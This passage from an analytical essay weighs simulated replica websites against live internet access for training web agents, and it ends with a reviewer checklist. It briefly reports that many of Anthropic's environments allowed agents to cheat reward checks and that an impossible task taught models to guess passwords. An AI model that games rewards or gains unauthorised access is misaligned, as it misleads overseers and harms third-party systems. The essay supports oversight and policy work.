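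Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half either encouraged cheating or made it possible, and temporarily removed those environments from future runs. A leading developer can therefore lose about half its environments for one kind of task at once, and a developer that trained only in simulation would have nothing to replace them with in the meantime. Live websites would not have solved the original problem, because a reward check can be wrong there too.

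### Why it might keep up

The best argument for simulation is that agents can practise logins and payments, which a responsible developer has to leave out of live training. If customers mainly want agents that finish tasks for them, a developer that trained only in simulation could even have an advantage.

WebHarbor's results by task type support this. On its own test, the replica-trained agent led OpenWebRL's live-trained agent by 13.3 points on tasks that required a login, its largest lead, and by 10.8 points on tasks that changed stored data. A rival that trained only by reading live pages would have to learn these skills elsewhere, most obviously on replicas.

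Replicas also seem to teach agents to look things up. In the comparison on live Online-Mind2Web, all three agents could validly attempt 139 tasks, 128 of which only involved finding information. On those 128, the replica-trained agent scored 15.1 points higher than the model its RL started from. Some of these tasks may have been easier because the replicas copied the same websites, but the result suggests that agents can learn to search and browse without live access.

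Live access is also becoming harder to get. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity over one that shops on Amazon's website. Kourabi and Patel expect Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict access as far as they can. If they do, a simulation-only developer's rivals will lose much of the live practice that it chose to give up. But a developer that negotiates access to a major platform could gain an advantage that replicas can't easily match.

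On present evidence, a leading developer would probably lose little by letting agents read from live systems during training but simulating their writes. How much it would lose by giving up live reading too is less certain, because no published experiment has compared training with and without it at the scale of a frontier model. A developer could measure the difference by training two copies of a strong model on the same budget, one with live reading and one without, and testing both on recent events and rarely visited websites.

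### Rules and what a reviewer should ask

No law or company safety framework seems to set a specific limit on live access during training. Anthropic's system card describes a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, which can include risks from agents, but that is different from a rule about which websites an agent may visit during RL. The EU's form for summarising training content has no question about such visits.

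Some newer company rules come close to a simulation-only policy. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic's outside testing partners must now verify isolation before every evaluation, keep cybersecurity tests offline by default and continuously monitor the model's actions. These requirements apply to tests, but extending them to training would be a natural next step, since reinforcement learning involves far more attempts and rewards the model for whatever works.

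More general laws create risks for both approaches. Amazon's lawsuit concerns a product that acts for customers, but a website owner could make similar objections to thousands of agents in training. Replicas risk infringing copyright instead. After United Airlines sent Garg's company a takedown notice for a near-perfect copy of the airline's website, the company removed the logo and renamed the copy "Fly Unified". Robin Feldman, a law professor, told The New York Times that training on such copies could infringe copyright, although courts may eventually allow it. If they don't, developers will have to get permission or use invented websites. Training on invented websites also transferred well in Weblica's experiments.

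Someone reviewing a planned training run would need to know the following:

- **Which environments can reach the internet, and how the developer checked.** A written statement that an environment is offline isn't enough. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access, and it found the fourth incident only after discovering them.
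- **What the agent can change outside the sandbox.** This depends on its accounts, payment cards and passwords, and on which kinds of request the network lets through.
- **Whether the agent can complete every task honestly, or stop if it can't.** An impossible login task taught Anthropic's models to guess passwords.
- **What the reward check counts as failure.** It should penalise unauthorised access and harm to others even when the agent finishes the task.
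- **Which model the developer used to test the environments.** Anthropic missed some ways of cheating because it had tested environments with older, weaker models and had not rechecked them.
- **How many live attempts the run will make, and on whose systems.** The reviewer can then judge the load on those websites, whether their owners have agreed, and whether people can realistically supervise the attempts.
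- **What will stop the run.** Someone needs the authority to halt training, and an automatic alarm should not depend on the agent's own account of whether its surroundings are real.
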